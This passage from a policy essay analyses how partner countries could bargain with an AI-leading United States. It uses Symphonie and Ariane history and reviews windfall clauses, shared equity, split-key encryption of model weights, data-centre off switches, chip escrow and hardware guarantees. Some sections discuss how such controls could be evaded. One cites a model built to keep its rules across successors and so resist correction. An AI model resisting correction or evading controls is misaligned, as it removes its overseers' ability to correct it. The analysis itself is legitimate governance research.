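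The partners' fallback sets the least they will accept. The most they can get is what the leader would lose if they left, which is 50 in both cases and corresponds to C in the earlier model. This limits how much a better fallback can help them after the lead. If the partners could make 45 alone instead of 30, their minimum would rise from 3 percent to 4.5 percent, but their maximum would stay at 5 percent.

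Before one member has a decisive lead, a fallback can be valuable to its partners even if they never use it. Suppose the two sides split evenly whatever they gain by cooperating. If the partners could make 30 alone, they would get 40 by cooperating. If they had let their own programmes decay and could make only 10 alone, they would get 30, so it would be worth spending up to 10 to keep the fallback alive.

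### A satellite without a rocket

In June 1967, France and West Germany agreed to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. Both countries already belonged to Intelsat, in which the United States held most of the votes. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), they wanted to catch up in aerospace technology, win more of Intelsat's contracts and avoid a minor role in satellite communications.

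The project seems to have brought some of these benefits before its first satellite flew. The CIA reported that Intelsat's members had accepted the principle of separate regional systems "under mounting pressure" from Symphonie's backers, some other European countries and Japan. Companies outside the United States received none of the spending on Intelsat's first generation of satellites, but 28 to 37 percent of the spending on the fourth. Symphonie was probably not the only reason for the increase, since European companies were also gaining experience from other satellites.

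France and West Germany still needed a rocket for their Symphonie satellite. In October 1968, NASA offered to launch the satellite if they could agree that it was experimental. *Europeanization of Space* (Venditti, 2019) quotes the American definition of "experimental", which excluded "regular commercial or governmental traffic".

O'Malley and O'Connell (1968), officials in the White House telecommunications office, argued in *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968* that launch services were "the one area" where the United States could protect Intelsat, because nobody could set up a regional system without them. They advised against promising a launch even to Canada, because France would then ask for the same treatment. They also worried that the heaviest users of long-distance communications would design systems for themselves and serve smaller countries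 only when it suited them. Hirschman's point about exit applies here too, since the countries most able to leave were also those best placed to bargain with the United States.

NASA's condition was less unfair than it later seemed. France and West Germany had called Symphonie purely experimental when they wanted American technical help, but within months, the CIA found, they were unofficially describing it as the first phase of a working system. The head of the French space agency, Robert Aubinière, told NASA's representative that he personally thought the American reply was good.

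The two governments planned to use a European rocket, Europa II, but it could carry only about 400 pounds to the required orbit. The designers had to drop one of Symphonie's three transmitting antennas to stay within that limit. Europa II exploded soon after launch in November 1971, and the European governments abandoned the programme in 1973. France and West Germany then approached both superpowers. The Soviet Union said it could not launch Symphonie until 1976, while the United States offered a launch in 1975.

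In June 1974, France and West Germany accepted the American condition and also agreed to follow Intelsat's decisions if Symphonie ever became a working system. Badenoch explains in *The unfinished Symphonie* that the satellites went up in December 1974 and August 1975, but their owners could use them only for experimental and humanitarian purposes. The threat to build a separate system had helped Europe win better terms inside Intelsat, but Europe still could not leave without rockets that the United States controlled.

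### What independence cost Europe

Europe did not commit to a new rocket until 1973, partly because the United States had offered an attractive alternative. According to Sebesta, a historian of European space policy, NASA invited Europe in October 1969 to join its plans for after the Apollo Moon landings, which included the space shuttle. Europe could not afford both a large part in that programme and its own rocket.

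Rogers (1971), in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, called launches the most difficult political issue in the talks with the Europeans, who insisted that if they gave up their own rocket, the United States would have to guarantee launches for their regional communications satellites. Later that year, Washington offered launches whether or not Europe joined the space programme, but it still wanted Intelsat's approval for separate international satellite systems. A country that closed its frontier AI programme in return for access to American models would need a guarantee similar to the one the Europeans sought.

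European governments finally made a deal in July 1973. France wanted a rocket, West Germany wanted to build Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the American shuttle, and Britain wanted a satellite for communicating with ships. Charles Hanin, the Belgian minister who chaired the talks, met each delegation privately because every government accepted that somebody had to make sacrifices but hoped it would be a neighbour. The governments agreed that none of the three projects would go ahead without the other two. They committed to seven years of work on the rocket, which they called Ariane, and France took on most of the cost.

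André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, later argued that Europe would never have agreed to build Ariane if the United States had sold it the two Symphonie launches without conditions. In a 1974 memorandum prepared for Nixon, which Venditti quotes, American officials suggested that a more generous launch policy "might undercut European interest in developing an independent launcher".

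Lebeau probably overstates the effect of Symphonie. West Germany owned half of the project and had the same grievance, yet by late 1972 its delegates preferred the American programme to a European rocket. France also wanted prestige and independence in television and telecommunications, and it had been developing rockets since the early 1960s. The American condition probably helped France persuade reluctant governments, but France also had to pay most of the rocket's cost and support projects that its partners wanted more than the rocket.

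Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979 (CNES, *Ariane 1 à 4*), more than six years after the decision to build it and 11 years after NASA's reply about Symphonie. Development cost about 2 billion European currency units, the predecessor of the euro, in 1986 prices. Two of the first five launches failed. Officials admitted that one more failure would have ended their attempt to compete with the shuttle (Echikson, 1983, *Satellite launch gives lift to Europe's space agency*).

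Ariane eventually gave Europe a very good outside option. It could even compete for Intelsat's business. *Ariane is less costly than the space shuttle* reports that Europe offered to launch an Intelsat satellite for at most $20 million, compared with $22.5 million for the shuttle. By the 1990s, Ariane was launching most of the world's commercial satellites.

Some of this success came from luck and modest aims. Ariane's designers used fairly simple technology that Europe had already developed, while the US shuttle was delayed and the United States temporarily stopped producing two older rockets. Satellites also needed much the same kind of launch in 1979 as in 1973. If an AI partner took six years to build a rival system, about as long as Britain took to build its own bomb, the leader's systems could have improved greatly by then.

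### Which threats would still work after the lead?

In Forethought's plan for an AI version of Intelsat, MacAskill lists several threats other countries could use to make the United States share control. Most of these threats would weaken as the United States pulled ahead.

| Threat | Why it could work before the lead | What could weaken it after the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold chips and chipmaking machines | The leader needs more of them to stay ahead | It may already have enough chips or be able to make its own |
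| Supply China instead | China might catch up | A decisive lead means that China could not catch up in time |
| Stop citizens from working on American AI | American projects would lose skilled researchers | AI could do much of their work, and some researchers would ignore the ban |
| Close markets to American AI products | American companies would lose customers | The leader could earn most of its income at home, and partners would lose the products |
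| Build a rival project | The leader would lose its monopoly and might have to race | The rival would probably start too late |

Closing markets seems the most durable of these threats, because the leader cannot stockpile customers and loses more from a closed market as its sales grow. But partners can only withhold money they have to spend. In the earlier example, partners that could make 30 alone could not withhold 200 worth of spending unless the leader's products had already made them much richer, and carrying out the threat would then mean giving up those products.

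Carrying out a threat to supply China would be dangerous for America's allies, because they may fear a Chinese lead more than an American one. The United States could also respond by withdrawing military protection. The allies might still make the threat if they thought the United States would concede before they had to carry it out.

MacAskill admits many of these threats seem unlikely today. They become more plausible if governments think superintelligence is close, because countries left out of the project might fear losing all their power. But in that case the United States would also expect to gain more from winning and would accept much greater losses to do so. Partners could therefore become more willing to threaten the leader while the leader remains no more willing to give in.

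The most extreme response to a coming lead is a preventive attack, and MacAskill's list includes cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and even war. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They think a nuclear power might take that risk again, especially if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself very quickly. But policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. These doubts are even stronger for partners without nuclear weapons, because they would be attacking the country that protects them.

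### Could partners use other AI systems?

Partners that left a coalition today could use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute estimated that these models lag the leading models by four to seven months. The estimate applied only to cybersecurity, but it suggests that a country could lose access to American models and still have useful AI. The leader also cannot withdraw a model that its partners have already downloaded.

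A lag of a few months would matter much more if progress sped up. MacAskill describes a scenario in which AI algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At a steady exponential rate, a partner four months behind the leader would be using algorithms about 46 times less efficient, and a partner seven months behind would be using algorithms more than 800 times less efficient. This scenario is speculative, but partners would need a fallback most if it happened.

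A successful coalition could also cut off the supply of new open-weight models. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ computing operations, and other countries would have to accept the same limit to remain in good standing. If China joined or accepted these terms, Chinese companies could no longer freely train large models and publish their weights. The partners could keep running the models they had, but those models would fall further behind the project's own.

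Running an existing model takes far less computing power than developing its successors. The European Union plans several very large AI computing centres, which would help its members run models on their own territory, but the leading American companies are spending far more on data centres. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Ariane's entire development cost, adjusted for inflation, would be less than about 1 percent of that.

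MacAskill suggests a quicker option, in which other democracies buy as many chips as they can and offer to use them only in an international project. They could contribute the chips if the United States accepted, or build on them if it refused. They would need to buy the chips before joining, because the plan's supply commitments might reserve the most advanced ones for the joint project.

A fallback may help partners even if it is worse than the leader's system. An older model could still help run hospitals, write software and reduce the damage from losing access to a better one, much as Ariane could launch satellites but couldn't send people to the Moon. Having this fallback would raise the minimum partners would accept, but it would do little to increase the most they could get, because the leader would lose little if they left and relied on older systems.

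### Why partners should bargain together

A leader can often replace one partner more easily than all of them. Suppose a leader has three partners and would lose 5 if any one of them left, because the other two could do most of that partner's work, but would lose 50 if all three left. If it negotiated with each partner separately, it would never have to offer any of them more than 5, or 15 in total. If the partners threatened to leave together, they could ask for up to 50.

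This is why MacAskill wants the other democracies to form a group before they approach the United States. Forming a group would give them more bargaining power at the start and make them a stronger check on the United States afterwards. If they waited until the project was running, some of them might already have private deals they did not want to risk.

Europe's experience shows how hard it is to keep such a group together. In November 1970, France, West Germany and Belgium warned other European governments that they would build a rocket even if nobody else joined them. Two years later, West Germany prioritised the American programme. The 1973 agreement brought the Europeans back together by making Spacelab, which West Germany wanted, depend on Ariane, which France wanted.

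AI partners could use the same method. The Netherlands might care most about its chipmaking industry, while Canada might want places for its researchers and Japan guaranteed computing power. If they agreed to accept all these terms or none, the leader could not win over Canada by offering research places alone. The agreement would still need a penalty for accepting a private offer, because a leader that expected to gain 1,000 could make a very generous offer.

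However, a group does not need to include everyone. In 1973, Maurice Lévy, the chairman of Europe's space research council, told a British official, "We don't need the UK", according to Venditti. Lévy thought France and West Germany could proceed with a few smaller countries and that Britain would eventually join them. AI partners could likewise start with the few countries whose departure would hurt the leader most.

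### When to leave, and what to keep

Leaving would do the leader much damage only if the partners left before its lead became decisive. If a rival project took six years, they would have to start it at least six years before the leader could do without them, and earlier if the project had to catch up first. But the leader might not have broken any promise by then, and the partners would have to give up a possibly enormous gain because they suspected it would break one later.

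Suppose the partners could make 30 by leaving now. If they stay and close their own programmes, they will receive 400 if the leader keeps its promise and 5 if it does not. Staying is better on average if the leader has more than about a 6 percent chance of keeping its promise. A leader could therefore keep its partners in the coalition with a promise it was very unlikely to keep.

Partners that dislike risk would demand better odds. With logarithmic utility, as in the earlier examples, they would stay only if the chance was above 41 percent. They might still disagree about whether the chance was 30 percent or 50 percent, and each month spent arguing would make leaving less effective.

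The partners could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance what would make them leave. The trigger might be a late payment, a refusal to let partners see the project's records, or private computing by the leader above an agreed limit. A partner could then leave without having to prove that the leader planned to cheat. The triggers should be easy to check and come early enough to allow time for a rival project.

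Forethought's draft treaty sets no terms for withdrawal, and its other rules could heavily penalize a member that left. That country might lose the right to buy advanced chips, which the treaty gives to members. If it then trained its own frontier model without permission, it would lose its good standing and all AI-related trade with members. These penalties would deter dangerous projects, but they would also discourage partners from leaving a leader that had mistreated them. The partners could not rely on a vote to punish the leader while it remained a member, because enforcement decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the United States would hold 52 percent.

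A better withdrawal clause would let departing partners keep a recent copy of the models, with permanent permission to use and improve them, much as ITER's members keep their licences if they leave. It would also let them keep their own researchers and the chips in data centres on their territory, buy more chips, and receive the current value of their shares.

Terms that let the partners leave with models and chips could strengthen their bargaining position even after one member takes the lead. Suppose these terms would let the partners make 150 on their own instead of 30, while the leader could make only 800 without them instead of 950. The partners could then claim between 150 and 200 of the 1,000 that the whole coalition would make together, or 15 to 20 percent instead of 3 to 5 percent. Their copies of the models would lose value as newer models appeared, so the partners would need regular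 updates to keep this advantage.

Such a clause raises O'Keefe's worry about recipients that take the model weights and leave, and it would put frontier models in more places where thieves could steal them. One compromise would be to give the models only to partners that left because the leader had broken the agreement, and to offer a refund to those that left for other reasons. Members would then need someone other than the leader to judge whether a breach had occurred, and a way to ensure that departing partners received the models.

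## Could law, escrow or hardware bind the leader in advance?

A withdrawal clause that lets wronged partners take the models with them needs a judge the leader cannot overrule and a way to enforce the ruling. Researchers have suggested ways to set up both before anyone takes the lead, from ordinary contracts to rules built into chips. The legal arrangements could start now, but they rely on the leader's own courts and legislature. Some of the technical ones might restrain a much stronger leader, but nobody has yet shown that they would work, and the leader would give up a great deal by accepting them.

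### A contract to share a windfall

The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) defines a windfall as annual profits of at least about 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In its illustrative version, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world product, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world product, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of everything above that. A company that made $5 trillion in a world producing $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 percent of world product, so it would have owed nothing.

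Signing costs a company very little because a windfall is so unlikely, which is partly why O'Keefe and colleagues think American directors could legally sign. But the promise is also a clear case of time-inconsistency, because the company makes it when it does not expect to pay, and the large payments fall due only once it is among the most powerful organisations in the world. The 1 percent bracket is meant to help, since a company that has already made small payments would find it harder to argue later that it never meant the contract to be binding.

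O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the rule of law might not survive a windfall. The company could out-argue its opponents, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. Among other countermeasures, they suggest giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in court. This would make the legal contest more even, but the company would have to provide that access while still disputing whether it owed the recipients anything.

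A company could profit by refusing to pay, even in a country with honest courts. *The windfall clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of the clause under English law, compares a certain payment with a chance of having to pay the same amount plus legal fees. If the company owes 488 and has a 70 percent chance of losing in court, refusing costs it about 342 on average, plus legal fees. The recipients probably could not solve this by writing in a double payment for breach, because English courts strike out terms that punish a breach far beyond the other side's legitimate interest. If the dispute arose before the windfall, a judge might also dismiss the lost profits as "remote speculation" and award nothing for them.

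English courts will not order a company to keep a promise if it received nothing in return. This would not be a problem for an AI coalition, because the partners would have supplied chips, money or restraint. Promising them a special class of shares might also help, since a court is more likely to order a company to deliver something unique than to pay a debt.

A contract with a company still cannot bind that company's government. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause could not override a tax on the windfall, and note that national taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them. They also acknowledge that the clause shares profits but leaves control of the AI in private hands.

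### Shares in the leader's companies

Under Bostrom's Open Global Investment proposal, partners would own part of the companies that develop AGI. Individuals, funds and governments around the world could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent per country. Everyone could buy shares with one vote each, while shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might go only to citizens of countries that accepted common rules for responsible AI. The American government would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell.

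Bostrom expects the government to be tempted to break these promises. American defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying and spreading their factories across politically important districts, but an AI company might employ few people for its size, and voters could blame it for destroying jobs. His main answer is to make influential Americans shareholders as well, so that they would lose money if the government seized the company. Multinational firms do something similar in countries with unreliable courts by bringing in prominent local families as co-investors.

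Owning shares protects foreigners only against measures that also hurt American shareholders. Suppose a company distributes 1,000 in profits and foreigners own 30 percent of it. Nationalisation without compensation would cost the American shareholders 700, so they would fight it. An 80 percent tax on dividends paid abroad would cost the American shareholders nothing and take 240 from the foreigners, who would keep all their shares and votes. The foreigners could challenge the tax, but probably in American courts, under laws that Congress can change.

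The government would also keep many powers short of seizure. It can block foreigners from buying a significant stake or restrict their voting rights, and it can use the Defense Production Act to make companies fill government orders first. It could also forbid companies to sell their best systems abroad. A Canadian pension fund might then own part of a company whose best model no Canadian could use, much as Iran owned part of Eurodif without receiving its uranium. Bostrom thinks fear of such restrictions could lead rivals such as China to keep their own programmes even if they held many American shares.

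For these reasons Bostrom would add some physical protection. A company could keep data centres, model weights and other intellectual property abroad, so that a government seizing its American offices would not get everything. If the United States reneged, other countries could seize the assets on their territory. Those assets would still matter after the United States gained a decisive lead, at least until it replaced them. The value of the shares, by contrast, would depend on a government that no longer needed foreign investors.

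The company's managers might not respect the shareholders either. Forethought warns that after AGI a chief executive could outwit the board and the largest shareholders, or start ignoring them. Bostrom intends Open Global Investment mainly for the period before full superintelligence. Its advantages in that period are that company law is well tested and that investors can already buy shares in many of the businesses involved.

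Shares also have the advantage that, unlike most promises, they can be sold before the lead becomes decisive. A partner that feared a tax on foreign dividends could sell to an American, who would not have to pay the tax and might offer close to the full price. The partner would have its money but give up any later gains. It would need to sell before Congress restricted such sales and before other foreign shareholders rushed to sell.

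### Votes in an "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's plan would create a new organisation that owned the models and hired one or more companies to develop them. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought's version of the plan reserves 10 percent of the equity for countries that keep to its training limits and have not attacked members. Half of that would be divided equally among these countries and half by population. Other members, including companies, could buy 23 percent in stages.

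Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no votes. Most questions would need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. Such decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the AI's behaviour, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. The plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but MacAskill's draft treaty leaves this rule out.

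The omission could be very costly for the partners, because shares without votes raise everyone else's share of the votes that remain.

| Holder | Equity | Votes if countries buy the 23 percent | Votes if companies buy the 23 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent | 52 percent | 67.5 percent |
| The other eight founders | 15 percent | 15 percent | 19.5 percent |
| Countries in good standing | 10 percent | 10 percent | 13 percent |
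| Countries that buy equity | 23 percent | 23 percent | None |

If companies bought all 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds. Under the draft treaty, it could then pass any major decision alone, including an amendment removing its partners' rights. It could do the same on the project's first day, before anyone had bought the 23 percent, unless the treaty counted unsold shares as votes.

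Restoring the founders' rule would fix this. A major decision would need two-thirds of the nine founders, so the United States would have to win over five of the other eight, and any four founders could block it. But the partners still could not force the United States to act, because all the other members together would never have more than 48 percent of the votes. For example, they could stop it from deploying a model, but they could not vote to release the weights to themselves.

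### Who could unlock the models?

MacAskill wants technical safeguards in case the United States ignores the rules and takes over the data centres after creating AGI. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the plan with fuller notes, MacAskill suggests doing this with Shamir's Secret Sharing. It works because two points fix a straight line, while one point leaves its slope completely open. More complicated curves need more points, and some need exactly six. The project could hide the encryption key in such a curve and give each founder one point on it. Any six founders could combine their points to recover the key, while five would learn nothing about it.

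The United States would therefore need five partners to unlock the weights, but six of its eight partners could unlock them without it. Releasing weights is a major decision, so the United States could legally block it with its 52 percent of the votes, but six partners would still have enough key shares to ignore the vote and unlock the weights. The draft treaty contains no rules on split keys that would settle the matter.

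American negotiators would probably notice this and ask for a veto. The project could encrypt the weights twice, with one key held by the United States and another that any five partners could assemble. Neither side could then leave with a working model on its own, which would remove much of the partners' protection. In the earlier example, partners could claim at most 5 percent of the gains, or 20 percent if they could leave with models and chips. The partners could reply that six of nine is already fairly safe for the United States, which would need only three loyal partners to stop the others from unlocking anything.

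Encryption protects a stored model better than one in use. Chips need the weights in readable form to train or run a model, so whoever controls the data centre might be able to copy the weights unless the hardware prevents it. If the project trained its best model in the United States, the American government could end up with a copy no matter how carefully the founders had divided the key.

### Who could switch off the computers?

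MacAskill's plan would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to off switches in the data centres. He concedes in a note that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this", and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

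Bostrom describes a third design, in which several countries hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages to the data centres. The machines keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the machines. Requiring permission to continue is safer for the partners than relying on an order to stop, which the leader could block just by cutting the cable.

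The table compares the designs in a project with 100 units of computing, assuming that the switches work and cover every data centre.

| Design | What the partners could do | What the United States could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Any founder can switch off any data centre | One partner could stop all 100 units | Stop all 100 units |
| Six of nine founders can stop the machines | Any six partners could stop all 100 units | Nothing |
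| Each founder can destroy only its own chips | Together they could remove 50 units | Remove its own 50 units |

If everyone held every switch, the United States could shut down the partners' half as easily as they could shut down the American half. If both halves were shut down, the United States might recover sooner, because American companies would have many other chips, even if they had stopped using them to train frontier models. The six-of-nine rule suits the partners best, since it lets them act together without giving the United States the same power.

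American soldiers and engineers could also reach any switch on American soil. They could try to remove it or move the chips to machines without one. If the partners switched the chips off without destroying them, they might only delay the United States.

If the United States lost the weights, it would still have its half of the computers, if the switches failed, and probably most of the engineers who had built the models. Suppose the best model had taken six months to train on all 100 units. Training it again on 50 would take a year, or about five weeks if researchers had meanwhile found a way to train it with a tenth of the computing. Until then, the partners would have 50 units and, if they had unlocked the weights, a working model to run on them. That could be a strong position, but it might last only weeks unless they used the time to negotiate or to improve their own system.

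MacAskill has become less sure that such a project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to make AI safe. A slower explosion would help the partners because the leader would have less urgent reason to break away, but it would also make governments less willing to build anything this elaborate.

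### Putting the leader's chips in escrow

In an escrow, a third party holds something valuable that its owner loses if they break a promise. Patell and Guest, writing about how to reassure adversaries, consider having the United States deposit money, chips or other assets that it would forfeit if it used a decisive lead to threaten another country's survival. They find three difficulties with this idea.

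One question is when to return the deposit. If the United States knew the date, it could break its promise the day after. Patell and Guest therefore look for something that could stay in escrow indefinitely while its owner kept using it. AI chips fit well, because the United States could house them in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Alternatively, the deposit could stay abroad until several years after the United States reached an agreed level of AI, which would give other countries time to catch up or negotiate.

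Rapid growth could also make the deposit trivial, as it could other penalties, and Congress might refuse to approve a larger one. The deposit could grow with the American economy. Patell and Guest also suggest, speculatively, depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

Finally, a country strong enough to overpower its adversaries might take the deposit back by force. The holder could reduce this risk by destroying the assets as soon as it saw an attack begin. The United States would then have to strike its adversary and the holder at the same time.

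Some of this is easier when the promise is to share gains with partners, because the deposit has to outweigh only the unpaid share, not everything the leader could gain by dominating the world. In the earlier example, the leader had promised 300 (30 percent of 1,000) and its partners' remaining leverage was 20, so a deposit worth 280 would be enough. The United States might also hesitate to attack the country that holds its chips if only a payment were at stake, even if it would do so in a struggle for survival.

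A broken promise to pay, however, is harder to recognise than an invasion, because a missing payment can look like an accounting dispute. A neutral country would be reluctant to destroy billions of dollars' worth of chips over that, so the penalty should grow with the breach. The holder might switch off 1 percent of the chips for each 1 percent of the payment missing, which would also discourage a leader from cutting the payments a little each year.

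The leader could still replace the chips. Suppose it gains 1,000 a year, pays its partners 30 percent and keeps 700. Chips held abroad produce 40 percent of the gains. If the leader stops paying and the holder switches those chips off, the leader keeps 600 a year until it has replaced them. If that takes two years, it falls 200 behind. It then keeps the full 1,000 a year and comes out ahead before the end of the third year, ignoring the cost of the new chips. If the chips abroad produced 80 percent of the gains, it would need more than five years to come out ahead. This kind of escrow can protect payments due over the next few years much better than a permanent share.

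It also matters who holds the chips. A partner could use the chips itself, which would make its threat to seize them believable but also give it a reason to invent a breach. This is why Williamson preferred hostages that were worth little to the side holding them. A neutral country that could disable the chips but not run them would be a better holder, because the chips would be worth less to it.

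### Rules built into chips

Hardware could enforce some promises without anyone having to seize anything. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used, or block computations that broke agreed rules. Changing the rules would require all the participating countries, or a large majority of them, to sign the update with their cryptographic keys.

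Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of assurance that such chips might support. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop one country from getting too far ahead in AI, for example by limiting the size of training runs or giving other countries a veto over new ones. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader pull ahead but keep it from threatening others, perhaps by ruling out technology that would undermine their nuclear weapons or by configuring new weapons for defence only.

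For partners that want a share of the gains, the most useful idea is a version of the balance-of-power guarantee in which the leader loads its best models onto chips in its partners' countries. The partners could use the models privately, and the leader could not take them back, but nobody could extract the weights or remove the safeguards. This would protect partners from a sudden cut-off like the one in June 2026, and it would address O'Keefe's worry that recipients might take the weights and leave.

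Making the leader share each new model is harder. In principle, its chips could be designed to run a model only after confirming that the partners had received it. Aarne and Petrie think this would be difficult without a trusted third party to manage the exchange. They think countries would more likely enforce sharing by other means, possibly in return for a market price. The partners might therefore be sure of keeping the models they already have, but not of receiving new ones.

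Sovereignty guarantees would do less for the partners. A promise not to undermine nuclear deterrence protects countries that have nuclear weapons or are under an ally's nuclear umbrella, but most of the partners rely on the leader's umbrella. A ban on offensive weapons would protect more countries from attack, but the leader could obey it and still keep all the economic gains.

Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer sovereignty guarantees, which require them to give up much less, but argue that countries that are behind should not settle for one too quickly. By the time the leader began to develop dangerous technologies that nobody had foreseen, the others would be far behind economically and technologically, and in a poor position to ask for more. They would do better to press for a balance of power while they still had economic and military leverage.

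The technology is a long way from supporting promises this large. Aarne and Petrie call both kinds of guarantee "relatively radical, speculative ideas". Limits on the size of training runs would be fairly feasible, but limits on what a model can do would require tests that a determined cheat could not fool. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the necessary hardware might take "several years" to develop. Existing security chips are a starting point, but their makers designed them for commercial use, where attackers are usually weaker than a government.

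Each country would also need to trust that no other had hidden a flaw in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival groups of countries could each supply a processor, with the chip locking itself if the two processors' results differed. Inspectors could then take apart a sample of the finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, examining one in every thousand produced would give inspectors a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of them. But a cheat might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model, and the inspectors would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it.

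A country that discovered a flaw later could exploit it on a huge number of chips and refuse to sign the update that fixed it. The leader would be the most likely to find one, because it would have the best AI to search with. The leader could also start making ordinary chips again, but no country can yet produce frontier chips entirely by itself, so this would take time and give its partners some warning. The partners' control over chipmaking would therefore support the hardware guarantees, but both would weaken if the leader built a complete supply chain at home.

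Hardware rules would also not bind chips that companies had already bought without the extra processor, so governments would have to register those chips and monitor their use. The larger the leader's stock of such chips when an agreement began, the longer the agreement would take to have much effect.

### Rules written into the AI

A model specification is a document describing how a developer wants its AI to behave. Patell and Guest suggest that American specifications could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. An AI trained this way might refuse to help plan an invasion even if the American government asked it to. MacAskill's draft treaty includes a related rule that limits on the specification should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

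Writing the rule down would be easy, and publicly removing it would embarrass the government. Patell and Guest would strengthen the rule by having the government record who could use model versions without it, keep their number small and follow a public procedure for any change. But the rule has serious technical problems as a guarantee, because developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to the weights can cheaply train the refusals away.

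Outsiders would also have to verify that every powerful American system they knew of still followed the rule, and that no secret system broke it. Both would be very hard to check, and the second might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Partners in a joint project would find this easier than adversaries would, because their own engineers could help train and test the models, but they still could not see what the leader was doing elsewhere.

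The rule would also have to survive each new generation of AI. A model that respected sovereignty could help design a successor that did not, unless it also refused to work on any successor without the same rule. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult and possibly dangerous. People may need to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a model built to preserve its rules through every successor would resist correction. The same method could also lock in a bad rule. And once the AI had designed a weapon or a factory, the leader could use it without asking the AI again.

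Even a perfect sovereignty rule would not make the leader pay its partners, because withholding money does not violate anyone's sovereignty. A coalition would need a more specific rule, such as one requiring the AI to refuse to help any member evade the treaty. The AI would have to judge what the treaty required. Truman and Attlee disagreed about what "full and effective cooperation" meant within six months of signing an agreement to it, and an AI trained mainly by one side's engineers might well share that side's reading.

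### Why the leader might refuse

Leaks are probably the easiest objection for a leader to raise. Bostrom argues that an international project with staff from many countries, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, would find it very hard to stop spies from taking models before they were safe to deploy. MacAskill's small group of founders reduces this risk, and five of the nine already share sensitive intelligence, but he accepts that more participants could make secrets harder to keep. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. The United States could provide that help without any partners. Splitting the key protects a stored model from a thief who breaks into one country's vault, but every additional data centre that runs the model is another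 target.

The leader could also object that joint decisions are slow. Bostrom compares a rapid takeoff in AI to a military campaign, which commanders cannot conduct by issuing regulations. MacAskill partly avoids this problem by letting the United States settle most questions by itself, but each decision to deploy a model would still need two-thirds of the votes. The harm from a delay depends on how close the nearest rival is. The United States would have a good case for acting alone if a rival were a few weeks behind, but with a decisive lead it would have time to wait for a vote. MacAskill counts the chance to pause for a few months as one of the main benefits of being far ahead.

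Loss of sovereignty is the hardest objection to answer. An off switch strong enough to restrain the United States after it had gained a decisive lead would also let foreign governments shut down systems on which American hospitals, banks and armed forces might depend. Those governments could threaten to use the switch in a dispute over tariffs. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today, and they are not sure that it should.

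The leader would also benefit from binding itself. In the earlier example of a sudden shift in power, a partner left because the leader could not limit what it would do a year later, and the break-up wasted 3 out of 10. A leader that could bind itself would keep the partner and most of that surplus. It would gain most by doing so early, when it still needed foreign chips and engineers. The partners would also need to test the switches and keys then, while they could still leave if something did not work.

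A narrower switch, which stopped new frontier training but left existing models running, might be acceptable to both sides. Nobody could use it to close a hospital, and the United States would risk a delay to its research instead of a national emergency. But the switch would protect the partners only while the leader still wanted to train a better model.
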